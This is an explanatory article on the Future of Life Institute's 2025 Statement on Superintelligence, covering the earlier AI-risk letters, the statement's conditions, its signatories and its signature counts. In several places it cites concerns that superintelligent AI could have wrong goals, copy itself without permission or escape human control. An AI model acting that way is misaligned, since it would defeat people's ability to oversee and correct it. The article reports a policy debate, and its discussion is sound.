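# The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its signatories from left, right, church and science

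## Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute and the open letters before October 2025

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence appeal that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a papal adviser, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. FLI had published an open letter with a related demand two and a half years earlier, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. That letter and two appeals by other organisations are the immediate background to the statement.

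### Superintelligence and AGI

The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A program that beats every living chess player but can do nothing else falls far short of this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding term for AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but writers define it differently. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times report, describes AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance at a wide variety of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes it as AI that is competitive with humanity's best at almost any task, which is not far short of superintelligence. A claim that AGI is near, or has arrived, therefore means little unless the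 speaker specifies which definition they are using.

The fear of losing control to AI rests on an old argument. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI, cited the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should expect to lose control to machines that outsmart them. Tegmark added that machines better than people at AI research could improve AI very quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), so superintelligence might soon follow AGI. He cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that put the gap at less than a year. If developers cannot yet reliably steer the systems they have, a gap that short gives them little time to learn. Doubters mostly dispute the timing. Roose reported in 2023 that some sceptics thought AI too immature to pose an existential threat and worried more about biased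 and incorrect answers. He also noted that researchers who feared upheaval sometimes did not explain how it would happen. Those doubts were about the chatbots of 2023, and Turing's argument does not depend on when machines outsmart people, so someone who thinks superintelligence is distant can still expect it to be hard to control.

### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: Tegmark; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *Our history* dates the founding to May of that year, with a launch event at MIT. Tegmark and Aguirre have led it since. In 2023 Tegmark was president and Aguirre was executive director. FLI's *Our people*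 page now lists Aguirre as president and chief executive, and Tegmark as chair of the board.

Critics of AI campaigns often ask who funds the campaigns. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, Elon Musk provided the seed funding for its first research grants soon after the institute was founded. In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a large unconditional gift, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI takes no donations from Big Tech, so it can offend the large AI companies without losing funding, though Musk, its first big donor, now runs one of their competitors.

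Early on, FLI worked with the AI industry, and people who built AI were among its signatories. In January 2015 it brought AI builders from companies and universities to a conference in Puerto Rico, where it circulated an open letter on AI safety that Musk and Stephen Hawking signed. A 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California, produced a set of principles for AI development. Bengio and Yann LeCun both signed them, though LeCun later became a prominent sceptic of AI doom. In 2018 FLI drafted a letter calling for laws against lethal autonomous weapons, and DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed it.

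### The six-month pause, March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and cover all key actors, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. FLI later explained that "more powerful" could be measured by the amount of computation used in a training run.

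Besides calling for a pause, FLI used the letter to warn of propaganda, job losses, machines that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation, and said that unelected tech leaders should not decide such matters. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs; everyone else saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, more than 1,100 people had signed, and the count eventually reached 31,810. The signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Some names were false, because the letter leaked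 before FLI was ready and pranksters added people who had never agreed to sign. Some of the real signatories had reservations. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed while saying that a six-month pause was probably not the best idea. The psychologist Gary Marcus cared more about propaganda than about extinction. FLI wrote in its FAQ that signatories did not have to agree with it "a hundred percent".

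Executives of the major AI companies were missing from the signatories, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) pointed out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that FLI had left out the "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, 2023). Musk's own business interests made the letter easier to dismiss as a rival's attempt to slow OpenAI down. The Los Angeles Times noted reports, soon after the letter appeared, that he was backing a ChatGPT competitor called TruthGPT. Within months he had launched the AI company xAI.

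Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper that FLI had cited in the letter, also objected, saying the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thought a six-month pause was far too little.

No major company paused. When the six months ran out, Aguirre complained in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that the companies admitted the risks but would not say when or how they might slow down. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written by the first anniversary, said that they had if anything sped up. The Decoder, an AI news site, likewise concluded in October 2025 that the letter had brought headlines and debate but had not affected the industry's pace.

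Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that he had never expected the letter to bring an immediate pause. He said his aim was to let people voice their worry without being branded Luddites, and by that measure he thought the letter an overwhelming success. His account should be treated with some caution because he gave it after the pause had failed to happen. FLI's FAQ of 31 March 2023 supports his account only in part. FLI wrote there that a pause by the racing companies was its "central hope", but also that the proposal could help channel political will.

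Aguirre could point to President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act, and the first global AI Safety Summit, held in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration. He did not claim that the letter caused them. At least the AI Act was already under way, since FLI mentioned its support for it in the March 2023 FAQ. The letter probably made the subject easier for politicians to raise, but nobody has measured how much of the later policy it accounts for.

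### The extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a 22-word statement. The signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a pause, a law or a regulator.

This time, company heads signed too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft. Meta's leaders did not sign. Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely, signed, as did Bengio, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Musk and Wozniak, the best-known signatories of the March letter, were not on the list at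 the launch. The organisers described a coalition of AI experts with philosophers, legal scholars, economists, and scientists who study pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate. The coalition was broad, but mostly in the range of academic disciplines it covered.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a letter to draw a wider consensus. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and Meyer quotes his worry that in a longer text "people might object to small details". Yudkowsky, who had found the March letter too weak, signed this one. He told Fast Company, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, that the sentence sounds true both to people who think the problem is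 more or less under control and to those who expect AGI to kill everyone by default. The Columbia Journalism Review likewise wrote that the signatories of the 22-word statement did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

Meyer gave a less generous explanation for why the company heads signed. He argued that the sentence made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that could limit their options later. The tech writer Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, speculated that the publicity was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Neither man showed that this was the motive, and Altman had already asked the Senate for regulation that month. Still, Altman's choices are hard to explain by his stated objection alone, since he had faulted the pause letter for lacking nuance and then signed a text that had almost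 none.

The result is hard to measure because the signatories had asked for nothing specific. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Campaigners could also quote it as an admission. Tegmark did so in a written statement to a U.S. Senate AI forum, citing the executives' signatures alongside Altman's January 2023 remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us".

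### The red-lines call, September 2025

The third appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, was addressed to governments. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 in her speech at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week in New York. Three nonprofits organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement.

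The organisers left the list open but suggested candidates, including AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, bioweapon design, systems that copy themselves without permission, and the impersonation of people. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, former Irish president Mary Robinson and, again, Hinton and Bengio. Within days, Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, responded at the UN Security Council, saying that the United States would "totally reject" international efforts at centralised control of AI.

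### What FLI could have learned

Hendrycks explained the thinking behind his own text. What FLI took from the three appeals is inference.

The earlier letters show that a short text attracts more kinds of signatory. Every clause of the pause letter gave somebody a reason not to sign. Some readers thought six months was too long, some thought it was too short, and others disliked the talk of nonhuman minds. The pause letter did collect more signatures, with more than 1,100 by 29 March 2023 and over 30,000 in the end, while the extinction statement had just over 350 at its launch. But these counts are poor evidence because anyone could add a name to FLI's letter online, while the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact.

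A demand to stop seems to deter company heads from signing. The May text, which Altman signed, made no demands, but it was also shorter than the March letter, and either difference might have persuaded him. Hassabis signed the 2018 autonomous-weapons letter, which called for a ban on something outside his company's main line of work. This suggests, though only weakly, that executives object more to a ban on their own product than to bans in general.

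FLI may also have learned from the pause letter to avoid fixed dates. In its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety described the letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame. That time frame made it obvious when the six-month pause had not happened, and FLI itself marked the day with a press release. The letter also set its threshold at one particular model, which developers were bound to surpass. A prohibition that lasts until certain conditions are met has no expiry date and isn't tied to a particular model.

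FLI could learn from the red-lines call that elected leaders and Nobel laureates will sign a demand for bans if the organisers leave the details open, and that Washington is likely to reject an appeal to the United Nations. But the call may have come too late for FLI to learn anything from it. FLI's website dates the October statement 22 September 2025, the day of Ressa's speech, which suggests that the text already existed.

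### The position in mid-2025

In 2023, the executives whom Tegmark quoted to the Senate said the creation of superintelligence would be difficult to stop. By mid-2025, the companies spoke of it as a product. That June, Altman described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company, and Mark Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI teams into a unit named Meta Superintelligence Labs.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government. In July the White House published a plan for winning the AI race that treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. FLI therefore had little to lose by asking for something the company heads would refuse to sign. But it needed signatories whom a Republican White House could not easily dismiss, and few such people had signed its earlier letters.

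## The statement of 22 October 2025: its wording and its signatories

FLI released the statement on Wednesday 22 October 2025, on a separate website with a short preamble above the text and a signature counter. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, announced that FLI had launched the initiative "today", but FLI's website now misleadingly dates this press release 27 March 2026. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October, as did other news agencies.

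### The thirty words

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories do not want it lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in".

The statement joins its two conditions with "and", so the prohibition stays in place unless both are met. It would stand if every computer scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public did not want it, or if the public was eager but scientists were divided. Opponents of development therefore need to win only one of the two arguments to keep the prohibition in place.

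"Not lifted before" also sets only a minimum. Once both conditions are met, a government could keep the prohibition for some other reason without contradicting the signatories. FLI did not specify what should happen if the conditions are met and later fail, for example because an accident turns the public against a technology that the law already permits.

FLI's condition about scientists requires agreement that development "will be done" safely, which is stricter than agreement that it "can be done" safely. Researchers might agree that a safe superintelligence is possible in principle but doubt that the companies now competing to build one will build it that way, and then the condition would not be met. FLI also requires control, so a benevolent machine that nobody could switch off would not qualify. Aguirre doubts that developers are anywhere near this. The Future of Life Institute's *Congress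 Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) reports that a study he published in November 2025 left him "more convinced than ever" that humans would not meaningfully control a superintelligence built on the current path. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, went further and said in the press release that superintelligence would by definition be beyond human control. If he is right, the condition can never be met and the prohibition is permanent.

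FLI did not specify how safe a superintelligence must be, and the signatories have different standards. Bengio said in the release that scientists must learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through the system's wrong goals or a person's misuse. Russell asked for "adequate safety measures". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk of everyone dying should be very low but need not be zero. He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. A scientific panel applying Bengio's standard could reject a system that Mowshowitz would accept.

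The condition about the public is even vaguer. "Strong" could mean a bare majority that feels strongly or a large majority that feels mildly. FLI did not name a country, so it is unclear whether Americans' support would be enough for everyone else. People might also accept superintelligence as a general aim but reject the particular system a company proposed to build, and it is unclear which they would have to support.

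Short paraphrases changed the statement's conditions. Hardin summarised them as a prohibition until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable", which leaves out the requirement for scientific consensus. That requirement is distinct from safety because scientists may not yet agree that a safe technology is safe, or may wrongly agree that an unsafe one is. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reported a call for a ban "until the public demands it", a much stronger condition than public buy-in. AFP wrote of an end to the development of AI that can outsmart humans and gave the conditions in the next paragraph.

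FLI's reasons for including conditions are a matter of guesswork. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, guessed that the drafters meant them as a concession to readers who would reject an outright ban. That is plausible, but he was not speaking for the drafters.

### What FLI left open

The statement has no addressee, whereas the pause letter was addressed to AI labs and the red-lines call to governments. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* described it as aimed at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, but Tegmark told the same reporters that he wanted to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in". Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported a call for a global halt, and the technology critic Tristan Harris, who signed, hoped the leaders of the United States and China were listening.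 A person can sign the thirty-word statement while wanting only a national law or only a treaty.

FLI also named nobody to judge whether scientists agree, and it is not clear which scientists count. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best but also have the most to gain from a favourable verdict. FLI may have meant scientists in general, but most of them have never worked on AI. It is also unclear who would judge public support, or how. A government could use an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and these might give different results.

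"Development" is the hardest word to turn into a rule. A company may train a series of ever more capable models without knowing which, if any, will be superintelligent. Prohibiting only finished superintelligence would be too late, so a regulator would have to stop the work earlier. The pause letter used GPT-4 as a threshold, but the statement sets none. thezvi reads the statement as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. On that reading, almost all current AI work could continue if superintelligence is as far off as many sceptics say. If they are wrong, the rule would restrict work sooner. In either case, someone would have to estimate the chance.

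The statement calls for a "prohibition", but Russell denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers admit it might cause human extinction. His description fits the requirement for scientific consensus, since most industries that make dangerous goods have to show that their products are safe before selling them. It does not fit the requirement for public support, because a superintelligence that met every safety measure would still be prohibited if people did not want it.

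The text contains nothing about penalties, inspections or military projects. What the critics made of these omissions belongs to a later section.

### The preamble and its definition

The definition of superintelligence is in the preamble, which FLI headed "Context", not in the thirty words themselves. It is part of a description of what many leading AI companies aim to build in the coming decade.

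In the press release, Hardin defined superintelligence more broadly, as AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". He dropped the preamble's "significantly" and replaced its "essentially all" with "most". A system that beat every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but negotiated badly and could not run a business would not meet the preamble's definition. It might meet Hardin's, depending on how one counts cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed list of them. Any prohibition based on his definition would therefore apply earlier, perhaps years earlier, than one based on the preamble's.

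Bengio's comment in the same release describes a still lower level of capability. He expected that frontier systems could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. That is close to what many people mean by AGI, though he mentioned it as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

Under the preamble's definition, the prohibition does not cover AGI that roughly matches humans, but not everyone read it that way. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* described superintelligence as "also known as AGI". Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, signed the statement, and his comment for the release was entirely about AGI. A better argument for including AGI than this loose usage is that AGI could soon improve itself into superintelligence, as Tegmark expects. If so, building AGI may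 itself carry a substantial chance of causing superintelligence, and a prohibition that permitted it would fail at its purpose. FLI did not settle the point in the text.

The preamble begins by conceding that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". FLI was separating tools, which it favours, from superintelligence. In the release, Hardin wrote that the signatories were not asking to slow AI development and wanted controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Neither text explains when a very capable system stops being a tool.

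After the concession, FLI listed the harms: human economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; national security risks; and potential human extinction. Signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had to accept that extinction was a serious possibility. In the 2025 statement, FLI wrote only that the race to superintelligence "has raised concerns", without specifying whose, so a signatory can care about jobs or civil liberties and regard extinction as far-fetched. FLI listed only consequences of superintelligence, however, and left out biased algorithms and other harms that AI already causes, which Gebru and her colleagues had accused it of neglecting in 2023.

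FLI ended the preamble with the statement's purpose, in words it seems to have taken from a 2023 predecessor, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The earlier statement was meant to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures who" took severe AI risks seriously. FLI repeated that phrase word for word but ended it with "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Common knowledge here means that many people share an opinion, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A private poll would have established what the signatories thought, but only a public list could let a doubtful senator see that Bannon and Rice had both signed and that every other senator could see it too.

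### Who signed

The scientists are the least surprising signatories, since Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all taken part in earlier appeals. The release counted five Nobel laureates: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn. It included Fihn even though the 2017 Peace Prize went to the organization she led at the time, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. By the end of October, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counted eight laureates.

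Several former senior officials signed the statement. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Rice, who had served under Obama, later ran Joe Biden's Domestic Policy Council. FLI said the signatories also included seven former members of Congress from both parties, among them Joe Crowley, a Democrat from New York. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, signed as well, having earlier signed the red-lines call. CBS News reported that several British and European parliamentarians also signed.

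The October list ran from the populist right, represented by Bannon and Beck, to the centre-left. Activists further left were mostly less prominent, and none of the best-known signatories is quite a left-wing counterpart to Bannon and Beck. Rice and Crowley come from the Democratic establishment rather than its left wing, and Robinson is a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The clearest sign of support from progressive activists is a petition with the same text by Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses.

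Prominent religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Benanti's signature does not commit the Vatican, just as Mullen's does not commit the armed forces.

Wozniak, Richard Branson and Andre Hoffman signed from the business world. The artists included Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Natasha Lyonne, Grimes, Kate Bush and will.i.am. Will.i.am uses AI in his own music work, so he at least did not sign out of hostility to AI in general. Yuval Noah Harari signed, as he had in 2023. Hardin listed Prince Harry and Meghan as "digital safety advocates".

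According to FLI's October newsletter, the signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, though the chief executives of those companies did not sign. The newsletter also lists two AI company executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. It does not identify Zhang's company, but the chief executive of Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, has the same name. If he is the signatory, the head of at least one company near the frontier signed. China's best-known signatory is Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang's and Yao's names matter because opponents of a ban often argue that China would ignore it, but two signatures are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

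The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The claim is credible, though nobody has a measure of breadth. The center's own earlier statement on extinction had signatures from company heads, which FLI's statement lacked, but none from anyone comparable to Bannon or the Sussexes.

### The order of the names

Mowshowitz recorded the first ten names that visitors to the site saw, in order: Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Wozniak, Branson, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen and Crowley. FLI listed scientists first, then business founders, then two right-wing broadcasters directly before an Obama official. The clergy, the artists and the Sussexes, who drew much of the publicity, came further down.

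The press reversed this order. The Associated Press headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), named no AI scientist. Reuters began its story with Bannon and Beck and named Hinton and Bengio in the second paragraph. AFP opened with Prince Harry, Branson and Bannon, and Transformer included a friar in its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Scientists had been warning about AI for years, so the unlikely combination of signatories was more newsworthy than the scientists' signatures.

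Hardin named Bannon and Beck in the press release's subheading, immediately after Bengio and Hinton, but left them out of his long paragraph on notable signatories. The release has comments from Harry, Robinson, Moore, Kim, Gordon-Levitt and several others, but none from Bannon, Beck, Rice or Mullen, so readers would not learn from it why the most politically opposed signatories had signed.

### How FLI explained the breadth, and how it recruited

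Tegmark's explanation was that criticism had spread beyond specialists. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," he said, and he thought the criticism had now "gone very mainstream". Aguirre presented the list as the public's answer to the AI companies. In the release he complained that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it approved, and added, "We did". He was referring partly to a poll that FLI published alongside the statement. The signatories, many of them famous and some invited, are not a representative sample of humanity.

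In both accounts, the breadth of signatories comes from a change in opinion outside FLI, which the institute only recorded. CBS News gave a more practical explanation, that the organisers included Bannon and Beck to try to appeal to Donald Trump's political movement while his White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. It did not quote anyone at FLI confirming this, but the explanation fits Tegmark's wish for the government to step in. It also fits FLI's October newsletter, in which the institute asked who would have predicted Bannon and Rice signing the same letter. The two explanations are compatible, because FLI could seek Bannon's signature for his audience but he still had to agree to sign.

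How FLI approached Bannon and Beck is still unclear. Neither the release nor the institute's newsletters for October and November 2025 identify who contacted them or mention whether the two men asked for changes to the text. FLI sent at least some personal invitations. Tegmark told reporters that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, without expecting them to sign. AFP reported more than 700 names on the first day, and FLI probably could not have gathered so many prominent people without approaching them beforehand.

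There is slightly more evidence about the clergy. The Future of Life Institute featured an open letter from evangelical leaders in its newsletter of 31 May 2025, almost five months before the release. So it was following evangelical opinion on AI by then, and may already have been in contact with some of the people who later signed. The institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) invited applications for grants to educate and engage religious communities on the race to AGI, with a deadline of 2 February, but those grants came too late to explain the October signatures.

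Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board before the 2023 upheaval in which Altman briefly lost his job. He may have learned about AI risk through her, but there is no evidence that she helped recruit him as a signatory.

### Doubtful names

Pranksters had added false names to the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its open-letters pages that it verifies some signatures by contacting the person directly or by finding a public declaration that they signed. Every published signature, verified or not, also goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. If FLI applied these rules to the statement, Bannon's signature is unlikely to be fake. An ordinary member of the public could still sign under an invented name with a working email address.

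Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, is the most doubtful of the prominent names. He probably praised the statement without signing it. thezvi lists him among the signatories and quotes his comment, but Beyer wrote that policymakers must consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers", which suggests he didn't count himself among them. FLI's October newsletter mentions seven former members of Congress but no serving member, whose signature would have been more notable.

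The site makes it easy to mistake people it quotes for signatories. Gizmodo noticed that FLI had included comments on AI from Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, none of whom signed.

### The number of signatures

The list grew fast on the first day. AFP counted more than 700 signatories, Gizmodo over 1,300, and The National (2025) more than 1,500. By that evening, FLI claimed over 15,000 in a social media post. Later figures are harder to reconcile.

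| When | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | more than 700 | AFP |
| 22 October 2025 | more than 1,500 | The National |
| 22 October 2025, evening | over 15,000 | Future of Life Institute, social media post |
| Days after the release | more than 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| Days after the release | 32,214 | thezvi |
| Late October 2025 | over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| End of October 2025 | almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
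| Late November 2025 | over 120,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, statement's website |

The July 2026 figure is just over half the June figure. It includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō's petition, and without them the site's total is 66,390, barely above the count at the end of October. The simplest explanation is that the site's counter stopped updating in early November. Alternatively, FLI may have removed signatures that failed its checks, or the larger totals may include other groups' petitions that are not counted on the site. FLI has not explained the difference on either page. Until it does, it is safest to say that the statement has between about 71,000 and 134,000 signatures.

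Most people who signed the statement did so within about five weeks, though FLI's figures differ on when signing slowed. The October newsletter and the July total on the site, taken alone, suggest that signing nearly stopped after nine days. FLI's other totals imply some 55,000 new signatures in November, almost as many as in October, and then at most about 14,000 more between late November and June.

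The early rise is impressive, since by the end of October the statement had about twice as many signatures as the pause letter ever collected. But by then FLI could directly ask the more than 60,000 subscribers to its monthly newsletter to sign, and the celebrities brought coverage that few petitions get. The totals do not separate newcomers from people who already followed FLI, so they do not show how many people changed their minds because of the statement.

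The slowdown is also poor evidence that support faded. People can sign only once, and those who feel strongly tend to sign as soon as they hear of a petition. Signing therefore slows when the news coverage ends, even if agreement is still spreading. Signatories who later change their minds usually stay on the list, and people who come to agree later might never visit the site. Measuring how many Americans agree with the statement, or how agreement differs between Republicans and Democrats, requires a poll whose respondents did not select themselves.

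## The reasons each group gave for signing

Few signatories explained publicly why they had signed. In FLI's press release, Hardin quoted eleven of the hundreds of people on the first day's list, and Beck gave his reasons on his radio programme the same day. The release had no comment from Hinton, Mullen, Rice, Benanti, Bannon or Meghan. For most of these six, the best evidence of their reasons is what they, or people close to them, had said about AI before October, though there is little such evidence for Mullen and Rice.

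The eleven comments should also be read with some caution, because several share phrases. Moore and Gordon-Levitt both wanted AI tools that "help cure diseases". Moore and Harari both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Harari and Hardin both used the phrase "controllable AI tools". FLI may have suggested wording to signatories, or they may have picked it up from FLI's earlier material. Either way, a shared phrase is weak evidence that two people reached the same view independently.

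### AI scientists

Hinton and Bengio helped create the technology they now warn about. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* noted that they share a Turing Award, computer science's top prize. Hinton added no comment to his signature, but he had also signed the extinction statement and the red-lines call, so he most likely fears that people will lose control of AI and may not survive it.

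Russell based his reason for signing on the developers' own admission that the technology might cause human extinction. He therefore doesn't have to prove the danger himself, but his argument works only if the developers mean what they say. Castanet noted that AI companies sometimes exaggerate their products' abilities, which makes them easier to sell. An executive who exaggerates a machine's power may exaggerate its danger too. But Russell was also worried himself, and FLI had consulted him on the pause letter two and a half years earlier.

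Bengio feared that AI systems could have the wrong goals, which researchers call misalignment, or be used maliciously. He was the only signatory in the release to mention malicious use. He also wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about AI. His comment therefore covers both of the statement's conditions, while Russell's covers only safety.

### Security officials

Mullen and Rice are the best-known security officials on the list. Given their careers, they may have signed because of the national security risks in the preamble, though Rice also ran domestic policy for Biden and could as easily have been thinking of jobs or civil liberties.

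Wolfsthal, the former National Security Council director, explained why he signed. He rejected the idea of a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists" and called AGI a challenge for all of humanity. He wrote that developers and their funders must not unleash a technology that could be smarter, faster and stronger than people, and just as lethal, until they know that it cannot escape human control. He was unusual in holding investors partly responsible.

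Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the bipartisan AI Policy Network, argued that it is prudent to listen when researchers warn of extinction and tech leaders build "doomsday bunkers". He added that superintelligence without safeguards could be the ultimate expression of human hubris.

Wolfsthal and Beall worried about superintelligence itself and did not mention China, although the usual security argument about AI is that America must build it first. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Trump had embraced that argument, and that Sacks had warned that regulation would threaten the American position. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first. An official who thinks control is achievable would conclude, from the same concern for national security, that America should race to build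 it.

### Evangelicals

A group of American evangelicals released a statement on AI in April 2019, years before ChatGPT. Christianity Today (2019) quoted Russell Moore of the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (not the Johnnie Moore who signed the 2025 statement), who wanted the church to insist that people use AI in ways consistent with human dignity, because God created people in his image.

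Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks this belief is the crux of the matter on the American right. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that people who hold it believe humans have a special place on Earth and "are not to be superseded by anything else". This objection could apply even to a superintelligence that never harmed anyone, because it might still supersede people.

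On 21 May 2025, five months before the statement, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, published an open letter to Trump about their concerns, which other Christian leaders later joined. The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) includes the text. They told Trump that he led the world "by Divine Providence" and that America had to win the AI race, but not at any cost. They asked only that he have a new advisory council or an existing body consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted powerful tools but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and they warned that virtually all religious traditions caution against a world in which work is no longer necessary.

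Moore's October comment opens with the sentence about tools and autonomous machines, almost word for word. It then adds that creating superintelligent machines would be dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. "Immoral" is a stronger word than any in the May letter, and a technical proof of safety might not resolve a moral objection.

FLI was also involved in the May letter. According to Perrigo, FLI representatives shared it with journalists, and FLI hosts the text on its website. The institute was therefore in contact with Moore's circle by May, which its newsletter alone does not prove. It is unclear who wrote the sentence Moore used twice. He founded a public relations firm and could have written it himself.

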